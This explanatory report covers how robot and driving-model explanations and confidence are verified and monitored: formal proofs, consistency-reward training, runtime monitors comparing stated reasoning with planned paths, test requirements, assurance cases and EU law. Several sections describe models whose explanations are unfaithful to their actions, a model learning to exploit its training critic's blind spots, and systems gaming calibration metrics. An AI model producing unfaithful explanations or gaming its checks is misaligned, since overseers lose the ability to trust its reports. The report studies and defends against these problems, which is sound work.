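A small example can be checked by hand. Suppose a robot brakes when 4a + 2b + c is above 4.2, where a, b and c are sensor readings. All three are 1, so the total is 7 and the robot brakes. Each reading may vary by up to 0.5. Letting c vary could lower the total to 6.5, and letting b vary as well could lower it to 5.5, so the robot would still brake. Letting a vary too could lower the total to 3.5, which is too low for the robot to brake. The whole explanation is therefore that a is 1, because the robot then brakes for any values of b and c within their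 limits.

Freeing a first gives a different explanation. With a free, the total can't fall below 5, but with b also free it could fall to 4, so b has to stay fixed. Freeing a and c together leaves at least 4.5, so b alone is also an explanation. Both explanations are proven and minimal. The proof shows that an input was enough for the output, but it doesn't identify which input was responsible. Wu and colleagues first free the features that affect the output least, which usually leaves a smaller explanation.

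VeriX applies the same procedure to images, using a solver that covers every permitted change at once. In an example with nine features, features 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9 can all vary together without changing the output. Varying 4, 5 or 8 as well can change it, so those three features are the explanation. For each of them, the solver also returns an altered image that the network classifies differently.

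The explanations don't always match what a person would point to. For a handwritten 2, the explanation included blank background, because ink there could have turned the digit into a 0 or a 3. Another network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. Its explanations included the line and, in some images, an empty stretch of the taxiway where a line would have changed the estimate.

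Explanations without proofs can often be wrong. Anchors, an established method, picks out parts of an image that are supposed to be almost enough to determine its label. Wu and colleagues overlaid those parts on 1,000 other images. The label stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs.

VeriX's guarantee covers only changes up to ε, which was 5% of the brightness range for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. A proof about such small changes can't show whether a car would still have braked if the cyclist hadn't been there.

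The proofs also scale badly. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that each check is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves all such problems quickly, and that the number of checks grows with the size of the input. VeriX needed about 3 minutes per digit and 14 per traffic sign. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds this up by merging neurons that behave alike and checking the smaller network, in such a way that the proof also holds for the original. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that gives smaller explanations in less time.

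*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses cautious estimates of the network's output to free many pixels at once. For one traffic-sign network this took 7 seconds on average, compared with 185 for VeriX+, and the explanations were slightly smaller. FAME may keep pixels that don't matter, but it never frees one that does. The largest network explained in the paper was a small classifier of tiny photographs. Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters and plans a path from several camera views, so a proof of this kind is far from feasible for it. A small network that reads a gripper's force sensor would be a more realistic candidate.

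### Training the text and the movement to match

Developers of large driving models have mostly tried to improve explanations through training. The method behind Alpamayo R1 rewards agreement between the model's text and its path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) rebuilds this check from the published description. The rebuilt check identifies actions in the text by searching for known phrases, identifies actions in the path by applying thresholds to speed, acceleration and curvature, and requires the two lists to match. Because it compares only actions, "Slow down for the parked truck" passes if the car slows down, even if there is no truck.

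Foutter and colleagues wanted to reward more than this last link. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then plans a path. They trained a second model, a critic called Pinocchio, to judge whether five links between these steps are consistent. For its training data, they took a large set of examples, deliberately broke some, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro label each link as consistent or inconsistent. On links it hadn't seen, Pinocchio had a balanced accuracy of 87%.

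They then trained the driving model on about 100,000 scenes. Its reward gave equal weight to the accuracy of the path, correct formatting, and

Σ ln cₖ

where cₖ is Pinocchio's probability that link k is consistent. The logarithm makes one clear contradiction expensive. Four links at 90% and one at 10% add up to −2.7, which is worse than five links at 70%, at −1.8.

The table shows how often each link held on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. The training scenes came from the United States. The middle column is for a model whose reward came from comparing its reasoning with an expert's.

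| Link | Rewarded for path only | Rewarded for expert-like reasoning | Rewarded by Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and description | 52% | 77% | 69% |
| Description and justification | 73% | 90% | 86% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Manoeuvre and path | 74% | 78% | 83% |
| Justification and path | 59% | 65% | 71% |
| All five | 43% | 58% | 61% |

Before any of this reinforcement learning, all five links held in only 28% of cases. Pinocchio's advantage came from the two links that involve the path. Comparison with an expert's reasoning did more to make the descriptions true, so a developer who cares most about grounding might prefer it. Pinocchio's paths were only slightly less accurate, with an average error of 4.32 metres, compared with 4.17 metres for the model rewarded for its path alone.

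In the 66 scenes with artificial hazards, the model trained with Pinocchio responded suitably in both text and path 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues present this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and about three.

A faithful explanation must pass all five checks, but a model can also pass them by planning its path separately and writing text that happens to fit. Rewarding consistency doesn't rule this out, because the reward is the same whether the model fits its text to the path or its path to the text. Only an intervention can distinguish the two cases, such as editing the text to see whether the path changes. Such edits moved Alpamayo 1.5's path but had little meaningful effect on ORION's.

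A critic's scores are also weak evidence in testing if the same critic was used in training, because the driving model learns to produce whatever the critic accepts, including explanations it accepts by mistake. If Pinocchio tends to miss invented vehicles, text that mentions them still earns the full reward, and training may make such text more common. A high score from Pinocchio would then partly measure how well the model had learned to produce errors that Pinocchio misses.

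Foutter and colleagues used Gemini rather than Pinocchio to score the finished models. But Pinocchio was trained on Gemini's labels, so the two probably miss many of the same mistakes. Gemini also painted the artificial hazards and judged the responses to them. In an earlier check, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples, depending on the link. Those examples didn't include any text from models trained to satisfy the critic, so agreement could be lower on the finished models' text. Blind human ratings of the finished models would be more convincing.

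### A decision that the planner has to follow

In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) change the model's design so that the decision it outputs helps determine the path. The model outputs one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) with a target, such as a stopping distance. A lookup turns the decision, its target and the current speed into a code for the planner. The planner receives nothing else from the step that chose the decision, although it still gets information about the scene separately.

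A planner could learn to ignore such a code. If the training data always pair a red light with "stop", the planner can predict the path from the light alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the planner several permissible decisions for the same scene, each with its own path, made by changing the speed along the expert's route. The planner then has to use the decision to select the right path. Without these extra paths, the stated decision and the planned path disagreed on 25% of frames instead of 2%.

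Commit2Drive builds on MindDrive, whose stated decision contradicted its planned path on 83.5% of frames. Commit2Drive's did so on 1.8%, but that was measured on a subset of ten routes, so the comparison isn't exact. In one simulated drive, MindDrive repeatedly output a decision to maintain a slow or moderate speed while its planned path accelerated, and it hit a pedestrian. When the researchers forced a different decision on the models, Commit2Drive's path followed it on at least 99% of frames and MindDrive's on 27% to 30%. Because this test changes the decision and checks whether the path follows, it is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a consistency score.

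The stated decision covers the car's speed but not its steering, and it doesn't include a reason. Because the car constantly replans, its actual motion still differed from the stated decision on 52.4% of frames. The link between decision and path is also learned, so it isn't guaranteed to hold.

The planner accepts decisions from any source, so a fixed rule can supply one instead. If a traffic-light rule triggers a stop, the faithful explanation of that decision is that the rule applied. Two such rules, for red lights and imminent collisions, worked without retraining, although the driving score on the ten routes fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6.

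### Catching a mismatch while the car drives

A monitor can compare a model's written explanation with its planned path during operation, without changing the model. To test this, Yu and colleagues built DriveAlignBench, a set of 150 moments in scenes reconstructed from real drives. At each moment, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote an explanation and planned a path. People first judged the explanation without seeing the path. They accepted it only if the scene supported its claims, the manoeuvre it described was safe, and its reasons justified that manoeuvre.

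Yu and colleagues rejected 50 of the 150 texts as unreliable, 43 of them at least partly because of false or unsupported claims about the scene. Texts about keeping to a lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but those about changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. In 26 of the 100 reliable cases, the planned path didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre, so 74 of the 150, just under half, had both a reliable text and a matching path. These aren't rates for ordinary driving, because the scenes were chosen for variety, and one person labelled most of the scenes.

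The monitor gives the text and the path to a judge, usually a language model, which rates their agreement from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. At first the judges received only the car's positions relative to the direction it initially faced, and they often mistook a bend in the road for a manoeuvre. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, and within its lane the car did move left, from 1.0 metre right of centre to 0.5 metres left of it. But the lane curved right, so the path ended 6.6 metres to the right and seemed to contradict the text. The same effect may have distorted Manalu and colleagues' count of left and right paths.

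The lane-aware monitor also uses the car's distance from the centre of its lane, taken from a detailed map. The table shows the results for the 26 inconsistent and 74 consistent cases. A higher F1 means the monitor catches more inconsistent cases with fewer false alarms.

| Judge | Caught, without → with lane data | False alarms, without → with | F1, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 → 21 | 15 → 4 | 0.61 → 0.82 |
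| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 → 21 | 16 → 7 | 0.62 → 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 → 23 | 28 → 16 | 0.58 → 0.71 |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 → 23 | 28 → 22 | 0.56 → 0.65 |

A small model with lane data did better than a frontier model without it, so the choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of judge. The rebuilt phrase-matching check reached only 0.38, which casts doubt on using similar checks as training rewards. Some errors remained even with lane data. One judge rejected a correct "stop" because the almost stationary car was creeping at a few centimetres per second. The monitor also has no data on the distance to other vehicles, so judges have to guess whether the car is keeping its distance.

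### Is a mismatch dangerous?

People judged 7 of the 26 inconsistent paths unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones (3%). If the nine unsafe paths had been distributed at random among the 100 cases, seven or more would have been inconsistent only about once in a thousand times. Inconsistent paths are therefore probably more likely to be unsafe, but nine unsafe paths are too few to show how much more likely.

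With every judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe paths that contradicted their text. It missed the other two because they matched their text, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have missed them. It also raised between 18 and 38 false alarms on the 91 safe paths, depending on the judge. With the best judge, 7 of 25 alarms concerned an unsafe path, so a car that braked hard at each alarm would usually brake when its path was safe. A simple monitor that did not use the text and checked only for other road users within two seconds' reach flagged four of the nine unsafe paths, with 33 false alarms.

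Yu and colleagues also collected 15 unsafe paths from unusually hazardous scenes. Five of the paths matched their accompanying text. The lane-aware monitor flagged 7 to 10 of the 15, depending on the judge, and lane data no longer gave a clear advantage.

Changing the alarm rule shifts the balance between false alarms and misses. With Qwen as the judge, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of justified alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of inconsistencies caught from 88% to 60%.

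The alarm must also come in time, as with the failure detectors that read a VLA's internal activity. Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second. DeepSeek typically took 3.75 seconds to judge one plan, and Qwen took about 30. Only Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, nearly kept up, and it raised the most false alarms with lane data. The researchers didn't time Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge. Checking fewer plans would help, because successive plans overlap. No one has yet tested whether acting on these alarms makes a car safer.

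### When the explanation changes in fog

Another possible warning sign is an explanation that changes when the camera image gets worse. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, each altered in eight ways with noise, fog, or darker or brighter images, and compared its explanations and paths with those it produced from the clean images. The explanation changed in about a third of the 15,968 comparisons. The path deviated by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

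These figures aren't distances on the road, because the formula in *Lost in Fog* appears to treat all 64 points of a path as one long vector. A shift of 1 metre at every point would then count as 8 metres, and the averages would correspond to shifts of about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point. The ratio between them stays the same, but the paper's 5-metre threshold for an unsafe deviation would correspond to only about 0.6 metres per point.

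The ratio only shows a correlation, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge. If fog hides the vehicle ahead, the model may stop mentioning it and stop slowing down for it, even if the text doesn't influence the path. A crowded scene could also make both the text and the path less stable than they would be on an empty road. Shared causes like these are the more likely explanation, because inserting a warning about a pedestrian barely changed Alpamayo R1's path in the simulator.

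A correlation can still be useful as an alarm. A change of text caught 65% of the deviations above the threshold and raised a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. It worked best with the lightest noise, where it caught 79% with a 4% false alarm rate. With the heaviest noise, it caught 63% with a 27% false alarm rate. In heavy noise, the model's text could stay fluent and unchanged while its path went wrong. Claims that the lane ahead was clear were also worded just as firmly for bad images as for good ones.

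The alarm can't yet work on the road because it needs a clean image for comparison, and a car in fog has none. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the texts from successive moments instead, or training a small model to recognise text that tends to go with large deviations. They haven't tested either idea. Comparing successive texts would miss fog that was already there when the drive began.

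An explanation that is false but stable and consistent with the path would pass all of these checks. Yu and colleagues tested their monitor only after people had removed the 50 unreliable texts, and a car on the road has nobody to do that. Other sensors could catch some false explanations. If the stated reason for slowing down is a vehicle ahead, radar can confirm whether there is one. This check fails when the other sensor has the same blind spot, and in the San Francisco crash even the lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg.

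## How can calibration and correct explanation be written as testable requirements?

Two evaluators who examine the same robot and the same records should agree on whether it meets a requirement. They are unlikely to agree on "The robot shall be well calibrated" because it doesn't specify the event that the confidence refers to, the conditions in which the robot works, the largest acceptable error or the number of trials needed. "The robot shall explain its actions" is even weaker, because a robot that displays "going to my destination" on every trip would satisfy it.

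Even a numerical requirement can be impractical to test. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) discusses a limit of one accident per million hours of daytime driving on major highways. Testing this directly would mean running unverified cars for a very long time, so engineers have to break it down into requirements for the sensors, the control system and other parts. A calibration requirement can be one of these, because engineers can compare the robot's confidence with the outcome after every trip.

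### A calibration requirement, clause by clause

The table gives an example for an imaginary hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. Its numbers are invented, and a real hospital would have to derive its own from the harm each kind of failure could cause.

| Clause | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Event | Before each trip, the robot shall report the probability that it will put the right box in the right ward's locker within 20 minutes, without touching anyone or needing help. |
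| Operating conditions | The requirement covers software version 4.2 in the main building, with the mix of hours, routes and crowding recorded there over the past year. |
| Subgroups | The failure limit applies separately to day and night trips, with and without a lift. |
| Measure | Evaluators shall count failures among trips with a reported confidence of at least 99%. |
| Limits | At most 1% of those trips shall fail. At least 70% of all trips shall both have that confidence and succeed. |
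| Statistical certainty | Evaluators shall show with 95% certainty that each subgroup meets the failure limit, in a test whose size they fix in advance. |
| Response | Below 99%, the robot shall wait for a porter's approval before leaving. If four or more trips fail in any block of 100 "99% sure" trips, it shall wait for approval on every trip until engineers have found the cause and repeated the test. |

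The event clause counts a late box and a bumped patient as the same kind of failure. At 40 trips a day, the 1% limit allows two or three failures a week, which a hospital might accept for late boxes but not for collisions. The hospital would need a separate requirement for contact with people, with a much lower limit.

If the specified operating conditions were only "the main building", a developer could run the whole test in empty corridors at 3 a.m. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes describing the conditions with a statistical model from which testers can sample test cases. For the hospital, the model would include how often a bed blocks the corridor or a crowd waits for the lift.

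Other conditions are easy to forget because people meet them without being told. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, suggest looking at how people are now licensed to do a job, and then at what the licensing process assumes about them. No pilot's exam checks whether the candidate would notice that a wing had come off. A hospital probably doesn't test whether its porters would stop for a patient lying on the floor, but it has to state that requirement in writing for a robot.

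The 70% limit is there because a robot can easily meet a failure limit by doing nothing. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic system that prevents all conflicts by grounding every aircraft, and recommend specifying a minimum level of service.

The response clause is necessary because someone has to choose the response beforehand. As Leahy and colleagues point out, a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened but can't determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. The "four in 100" rule is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the true failure rate is 1%, it raises a false alarm in about 2% of blocks. If the rate has risen to 5%, it catches the problem in 74%.

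### Why a confidence threshold can't be the requirement

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, conclude that a confidence threshold can't serve as a requirement, because models' confidence values aren't precisely calibrated. That rules out the simpler requirement that the robot act alone only when its confidence is at least 99%. They compare two ways of getting a confidence value from image classifiers. The two methods separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but one generally gave lower values, so a threshold of 0.7 for that method had much the same effect as 0.9 for the other. Requiring 0.9 for both would have needlessly rejected answers from the method with lower values.

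They propose setting limits on two measures from earlier research instead. Both count an answer as "certain" if its confidence is at or above a chosen threshold:

- the Remaining Error Rate (RER) is the share of all inputs that the system classifies wrongly with certainty;
- the Remaining Accuracy Rate (RAR) is the share of all inputs that it classifies correctly with certainty.

The requirement sets a maximum for RER and a minimum for RAR, and the developer finds a suitable threshold each time the model is trained. On German traffic signs, some methods achieved an RAR above 80% with an RER below 0.1%. RER alone isn't enough because, as Bloomfield and colleagues note, a system that is never certain has an RER of zero. The measures also assume that the system has a safe fallback when it is uncertain, such as a car slowing to a stop. For the hospital robot, the fallback is the porter's approval.

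RER is a share of all inputs, so it can hide poor calibration. Suppose one robot is "certain" on 800 of 1,000 trips and fails 8 of them, while another is certain on only 100 and fails 5. The second has the lower RER, 0.5% against 0.8%, although its certainty is wrong five times as often. The failure rate among certain trips is

RER / (RER + RAR)

which is 1% for the first robot and 5% for the second. The illustrative requirement limits this rate directly, and its 70% clause is a minimum RAR. It does use 99% as a threshold, both to define which trips to count and to decide when the robot must wait for a porter, but the robot passes or fails on how those trips turn out. If a new software version produces different raw scores, the developer has to recalibrate them until "99%" again means what it says.

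### Why 299 trials?

If the robot's true failure rate on "99% sure" trips were 1%, the chance of n such trips without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% at 299 trips, where it is 4.95%. A robot that completes all 299 has therefore shown with 95% certainty that its failure rate doesn't exceed 1%, since a robot with a higher rate would do so less than one time in twenty. In general,

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

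where p is the failure limit, or roughly 3/p. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 trips without a failure. Trips with lower confidence don't count, so a robot that is 99% sure on three-quarters of its trips needs about 400 trips for each subgroup, or 1,600 for all four.

A test that allows one failure needs 473 trips instead of 299, and a test that allows two needs 628. Evaluators must choose one of these tests before they start. If they plan for 299 trips and extend the test to 473 only when a failure occurs, a robot with a 1% failure rate gets two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

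Failing the test doesn't prove that a robot is overconfident, because good robots often fail it too. A robot that reports 99% confidence and fails 1% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it has only a 5% chance of completing 299 trips without a failure. At a true failure rate of 0.5% the chance is 22%, and at 0.1% it is 74%. A developer who expects a failure rate close to the limit should plan a much larger test that allows several failures.

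The calculation assumes that the trips are independent and have the same chance of failure. Three hundred runs along one quiet corridor in a single night are unlikely to be independent, because whatever makes the first run succeed will probably make the rest succeed too. Evaluators should spread the trips over different days, routes and levels of crowding, in the proportions that the operating conditions specify. They should also exclude trips that the developer used to calibrate the robot's confidence.

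The count of test trips starts again from zero after retraining. Bloomfield and colleagues state that test results support a reliability claim only for the software version that produced them. They think carrying results over between versions of a learned component is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the internal changes in enough detail. A retrained network may handle beds better and glass doors worse. A company that updates its software every month may be unable to complete 2,995 trips per version and subgroup.

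Earlier evidence can shorten the test if engineers can justify it. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, which takes a limited prior belief and assumes the worst case consistent with it. If engineers are already 90% sure, from other evidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, this method requires 83 trips without a failure to make them 95% sure that it is at most 1%. If they start out only 10% sure, it requires 569, which is more than they would need without any prior belief. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea to estimate a range for the rate of events that a robot has never experienced, such as a catastrophic failure.

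### An explanation requirement with three tests

An explanation requirement needs some clauses that a calibration requirement doesn't. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) write in *From Quality Properties to Practice* that it must specify who needs the explanation, in what context, in what form and detail, and how evaluators will accept or reject it. Too little detail makes the requirement hard to validate, and too much can make it infeasible. They also warn against just asking people what they want explained, because people tend to say yes to any explanation offered. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds that developers have no detailed definition of an explainable robot to reuse, so they have to consult all the groups affected. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) propose common definitions and structured requirements to fill this gap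 in *In Terms of Explainability*.

For the hospital robot, the requirement could begin, for example: "Whenever the robot stops for more than five seconds or leaves its planned route, its screen shall tell passers-by, in one sentence, what it is doing and which object or rule caused it." An evaluator has to test grounding, action consistency and faithfulness separately, because an explanation can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

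| Property | Test | Evidence required | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Staff compare every claim about the surroundings with video from fixed ceiling cameras. | At least 95% of explanations contain no false claim. | A true explanation may leave out the most important object. |
| Action consistency | Software compares the stated manoeuvre with the wheel record for the next five seconds. | At least 95% of manoeuvres match. | The manoeuvre can match even if the stated reason is false or irrelevant. |
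| Faithfulness | Staff stage a scene, then repeat it without the stated cause, and again without a different object. | In at least 95% of scenes, removing the stated cause changes the action and removing the other object doesn't. | The test covers only the causes that staff thought of staging. |

Demonstrating a success rate of at least 95% with 95% statistical confidence takes 59 test cases with no errors, or 93 with one. If the robot fails, the response clause could require the screen to show the manoeuvre without a reason until the robot passes again.

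The grounding test needs a second test that catches omissions, such as placing an object in the robot's way and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Nguyen and colleagues score mentions, accuracy and invented objects separately in their driving tests. The separate scores matter because ORION mentioned traffic lights at least 99% of the time when they were 10 to 20 metres away, but its accuracy about their colour was only 54% to 70%. Three language models labelled the texts by majority vote and agreed almost perfectly with people on 200 samples, so much of the checking can be automated. But Nguyen and colleagues knew from the simulator what was really there, while a hospital has to get that information from its cameras.

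The faithfulness test can reject a faithful explanation if an action has two sufficient causes. Suppose a trolley blocks the corridor and the fire door behind it is shut. The robot takes a detour and gives the trolley as its reason. It would take the same detour if staff removed the trolley, so the explanation fails the test. Staff should therefore stage test scenes with a single sufficient cause.

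The other way to test faithfulness is to edit the stated reasoning and see whether the movement changes. This works only for robots that write their reasons before they move. If software reads the reason from a decision log afterwards, editing the sentence can't change the movement, even if the sentence is faithful. For a VLA that writes first, evaluators should run both tests and compare the effect of each edit with that of a harmless paraphrase, as Manalu and colleagues did. Nguyen and colleagues caution that a strong camera signal can mask the text's influence, so finding no effect in a single scene is weak evidence that the text has none.

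### From test results to an assurance case

An assurance case connects such results to the main claim, for example that the robot is safe enough to work among patients. In Bloomfield and colleagues' notation, claims rest on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest directly on evidence, with an argument for each step. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk. The 299 trips would support the narrow claim that version 4.2 meets its failure limit on, say, day trips without a lift, but not any claim about the new wing.

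Bloomfield and colleagues also ask engineers to write down "defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt a claim. Some contradict the claim, such as five failures in the maintenance log that the evaluators never counted. Others undermine the evidence, such as the discovery that all the trips took place in August, when half the wards were empty. Engineers must answer each defeater with new evidence or weaken the claim.

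Evidence can also look stronger than it is when different tests share a weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such dependence. If the ceiling cameras can't see the floor next to the lockers, evaluators counting failures and staff checking explanations could both miss a dropped box, and the two tests would agree on the wrong result. Evaluators also can't simply add ten thousand simulated trips to 299 real ones.

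An assurance case can go out of date while the robot is in use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues for continuous assurance cases, in which evidence from operation can strengthen or invalidate a claim. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring claims and reopening any that score below a set level, such as 0.95. When the software changes, engineers sort the reopened claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and estimate the cost of new evidence.

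So far Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part for the design stage, which they illustrate with a nuclear inspection robot, so we don't yet know how well reopening claims works in practice. The score also can't be checked the way the robot's confidence in a trip can. A hospital can check "99% sure" against thousands of deliveries, but it has far too few claims scored 0.95 to find out whether 95% of them are true.

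### Combining confidence in a proof's assumptions

Some of the evidence may be a mathematical proof that holds only under stated assumptions. Suppose engineers prove that the hospital robot always stops before touching a person, as long as the floor is dry and the lidar's error stays below 5 centimetres. The robot then needs to estimate how likely both assumptions are to hold at any moment.

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) prove safety under explicit assumptions, build a calibrated monitor for each assumption, and combine the monitors' outputs according to the logic of the proof. If the proof needs both assumptions, the simplest combination is the product. With 95% confidence in the dry-floor assumption and 98% in the lidar assumption, the robot has about 93% confidence that the proof applies, and it could slow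 down if that is too low.

This was tested on a simulated car that has to get up a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, each with two monitors. The table shows how well the monitors' outputs predicted safety. The first number is the expected calibration error (ECE). The second is the largest overconfidence in any group of outputs with similar confidence, and a negative number means the monitor was underconfident in every group.

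| Confidence from | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 0.285, 0.456 | 0.111, 0.316 |
| Second monitor | 0.241, 0.436 | 0.239, 0.317 |
| Product of both | 0.129, 0.180 | 0.107, 0.184 |
| Product, squared | 0.213, 0.175 | 0.239, −0.044 |

The product was better calibrated than either monitor, though only slightly better than the best one for the underwater vehicle. It was still about 18 points too high in its worst group. Squaring the product, a deliberately cautious choice, removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but not for the car, and raised the ECE for both.

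Ruchkin and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the chance that both assumptions hold. If neither monitor is ever wrong by more than 5 percentage points and the product of their confidences is 90%, that chance is at least 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. The proof assumes, among other things, that the two assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known.

A shared cause of failure can be dangerous to ignore, depending on the logic of the proof. If the proof needs both assumptions to hold, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives too low a figure, which is a safe error. If the proof needs only one of two sensors to work, assuming independence gives too high a figure, which is dangerous. When each sensor has a 90% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 99% if they fail independently, but only 90% if the same glare blinds both.

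### What formal verification can establish

Formal verification can prove that a model of the robot's software never breaks a rule. Model checking, for example, explores every state that the model can reach, which testing can't do. Fisher and colleagues stress that the result is only as accurate as the model and the requirement. They divide an autonomous system into three layers: quick reactions such as steering, rules such as "wait at a closed fire door", and principles for situations where a rule should give way, such as when the robot needs to clear the corridor for an emergency team. Model checking is already widely used for rule-following software.

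An engineer could prove in this way that the hospital robot never leaves without approval when its confidence is below 99%. The proof couldn't show that the 99% is accurate, because that depends on how often trips succeed in real corridors. Engineers therefore still need to check calibration by counting successful and failed trips, however much of the software they can verify.

Proofs for robots tend to concern small models. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes a way to turn written requirements into formal checks and use the results in an assurance case. One of its examples is a mail robot, similar to the hospital robot, whose model has 8 states and 11 transitions. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) extends FRET, a NASA tool, to formalize requirements that contain probabilities.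 Such tools remove ambiguity from requirements like the failure limit, but they can't determine whether 1% is an acceptable limit for a hospital.

Researchers can prove some properties of a trained network, but *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) lists scale and the narrow range of provable properties as open problems. More basically, nobody can define mathematically what a person looks like to a camera, so nobody can prove that the network detects every person. Engineers can prove that the robot stops whenever the network reports a person within two metres, but that proof would still be valid if the network missed someone and the robot didn't stop. Leahy and colleagues call the verification of decisions by opaque AI components an unsolved problem.

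One approach is to make learned parts output something that software can check. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, trains robot skills that predict what each movement will achieve, so that a planner can follow progress and replan. Quartey describes the resulting behaviour as assessable "under the assumptions of their models", so the assessment depends on those assumptions. A space-debris robot discussed by Farrell and colleagues shows why such assumptions need physical tests. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements for grasping debris, and runtime monitors detected the faults the engineers injected. But some requirements that the robot seemed to meet in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

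### Will developers just optimise the numbers?

A developer could meet these limits without making the hospital any safer. The robot could report 98% for every awkward trip and leave the porters to approve them, or the developer could argue that brushing against a coat isn't "touching anyone". The robot could also give only vague explanations that are hardly ever wrong, such as "waiting because the way is blocked". If the developer knew that the faithfulness test used trolleys, they could train the robot to respond perfectly only to trolleys.

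Some of these tricks can be prevented. The simplest ones fail when limits are paired so that gaming one makes the other harder to meet, which is why the calibration requirement has a minimum share of confident successes as well as a failure limit. Evaluators can also stage scenes that the developer hasn't seen, use judges that played no part in training, and track harm directly. If porters report more near misses, the hospital should believe them and treat their reports as a defeater for the safety claim, even if the robot meets all its limits.

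Dropping the numbers wouldn't remove the incentive either, because a vendor whose robot only has to be "well calibrated" can wait for the results and then choose the measure on which the robot scores best.

The objection is strongest for rare, serious harm, because checking for it directly takes too long. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot injures someone on fewer than one trip in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trips without an injury, or about two years at 40 trips a day. Until then the hospital has to rely on substitute measures such as calibration and near misses, and a developer can learn to satisfy those long before there are enough trips to tell whether doing so reduces injuries.

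## What do laws and standards require of a robot's confidence and explanations?

By 2028, European law will probably require many robots to come with a tested accuracy figure, and it will require some to tell their operators what they are going to do and why. It doesn't require a robot's confidence to be calibrated or its stated reasons to be faithful. A voluntary standard and the European guidance for aviation go further, but they let developers set most of the limits.

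### Which robots fall under which law?

Two EU laws matter most. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and covers most robots that work in factories, warehouses and hospitals. The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its main safety requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Systems used for the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, are usually high-risk too.

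In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements and changed how they apply to machinery. Originally, they would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machines, as a UK government memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly explains. The European Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead.

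| Robot | Main EU safety law | How the AI Act's high-risk requirements reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse arm, hospital delivery robot | Machinery Regulation | Through additions to that regulation, by 2 August 2028 |
| Surgical robot | Medical device law | Directly, from 2 August 2028 |
| Self-driving car | Vehicle approval law | Through future rules under that law |
| Aircraft or drone | Aviation law | Through future rules under that law |
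| Robot whose software rates employees | Depends on the machine | Directly for the rating software, from 2 December 2027 |

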